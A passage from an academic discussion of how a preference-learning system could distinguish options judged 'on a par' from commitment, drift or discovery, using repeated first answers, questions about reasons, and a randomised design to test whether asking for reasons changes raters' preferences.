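The Parity Model is useful for a learner because the system marks A and B as on a par *before* the person commits, so it can record both the earlier parity and the later preference. But the system must already be able to identify which comparisons are hard. In the recruitment version, this depends on criteria that people program into it, so the model does not show how to recover a permissible set from choices.

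The system also has to distinguish commitment from drift. If a user drifts into sending B and the system records a commitment to kindness, it may stop flagging the choice between A+ and B, even though the user still finds them on a par.

### First answers and reasons

A learner without such a system could try to observe people before they commit, by recording their first answers. One first answer from each person is not enough, because people who commit when they first choose between A and B give the same pattern of answers as a divided population.

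A series of first answers is more informative. The researcher could ask each person about ten different pairs like A and B, each with a frank reply and a kind one that score the same at a weight of 0.5. Someone who draws a new weight from 0.3 to 0.7 each time would favour the same quality in all ten only about 0.2% of the time. Answers that are mixed at first and then consistently favour kindness would show a change that a divided population would not produce. The method fails for people who commit at the first question. It also cannot distinguish commitment from discovery, since a person who works out that the correct weight is 0.35 would show the same change.

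Asking about reasons could help show whether a person discovered the correct weight or committed to B. After the person's answers settle, the researcher asks whether picking A at the start would have been a mistake. Someone who discovered the correct weight should say yes, while someone who committed to B can say no, even if picking A would be a mistake for them now. The question has to be about the earlier choice because the commitment may since have given the person a decisive reason to prefer B.

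It is unclear how far to trust the replies. Two research assistants coded the explanations that Agranov and Ortoleva's students gave. They disagreed about the broad category, such as whether the student had varied their answers on purpose, in only 4 of 79 cases, but the correlation between their codes for specific motives was 0.62. A learner that needs to tell "I decided" from "I realised" would be relying on the less reliable codes for specific motives. Adeney's finding that few mixtures fit hedging is also hard to reconcile with how many students said they were hedging, although the tasks differed.

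Asking raters for reasons may itself cause the commitment. A rater who has to defend choosing B may start to care more about kindness. To check, a researcher could ask a random half of the raters for reasons after every choice and the other half only at the end. If the first group's answers settle sooner, being asked for reasons is changing their preferences, and the second group's choices would be the better record of parity.
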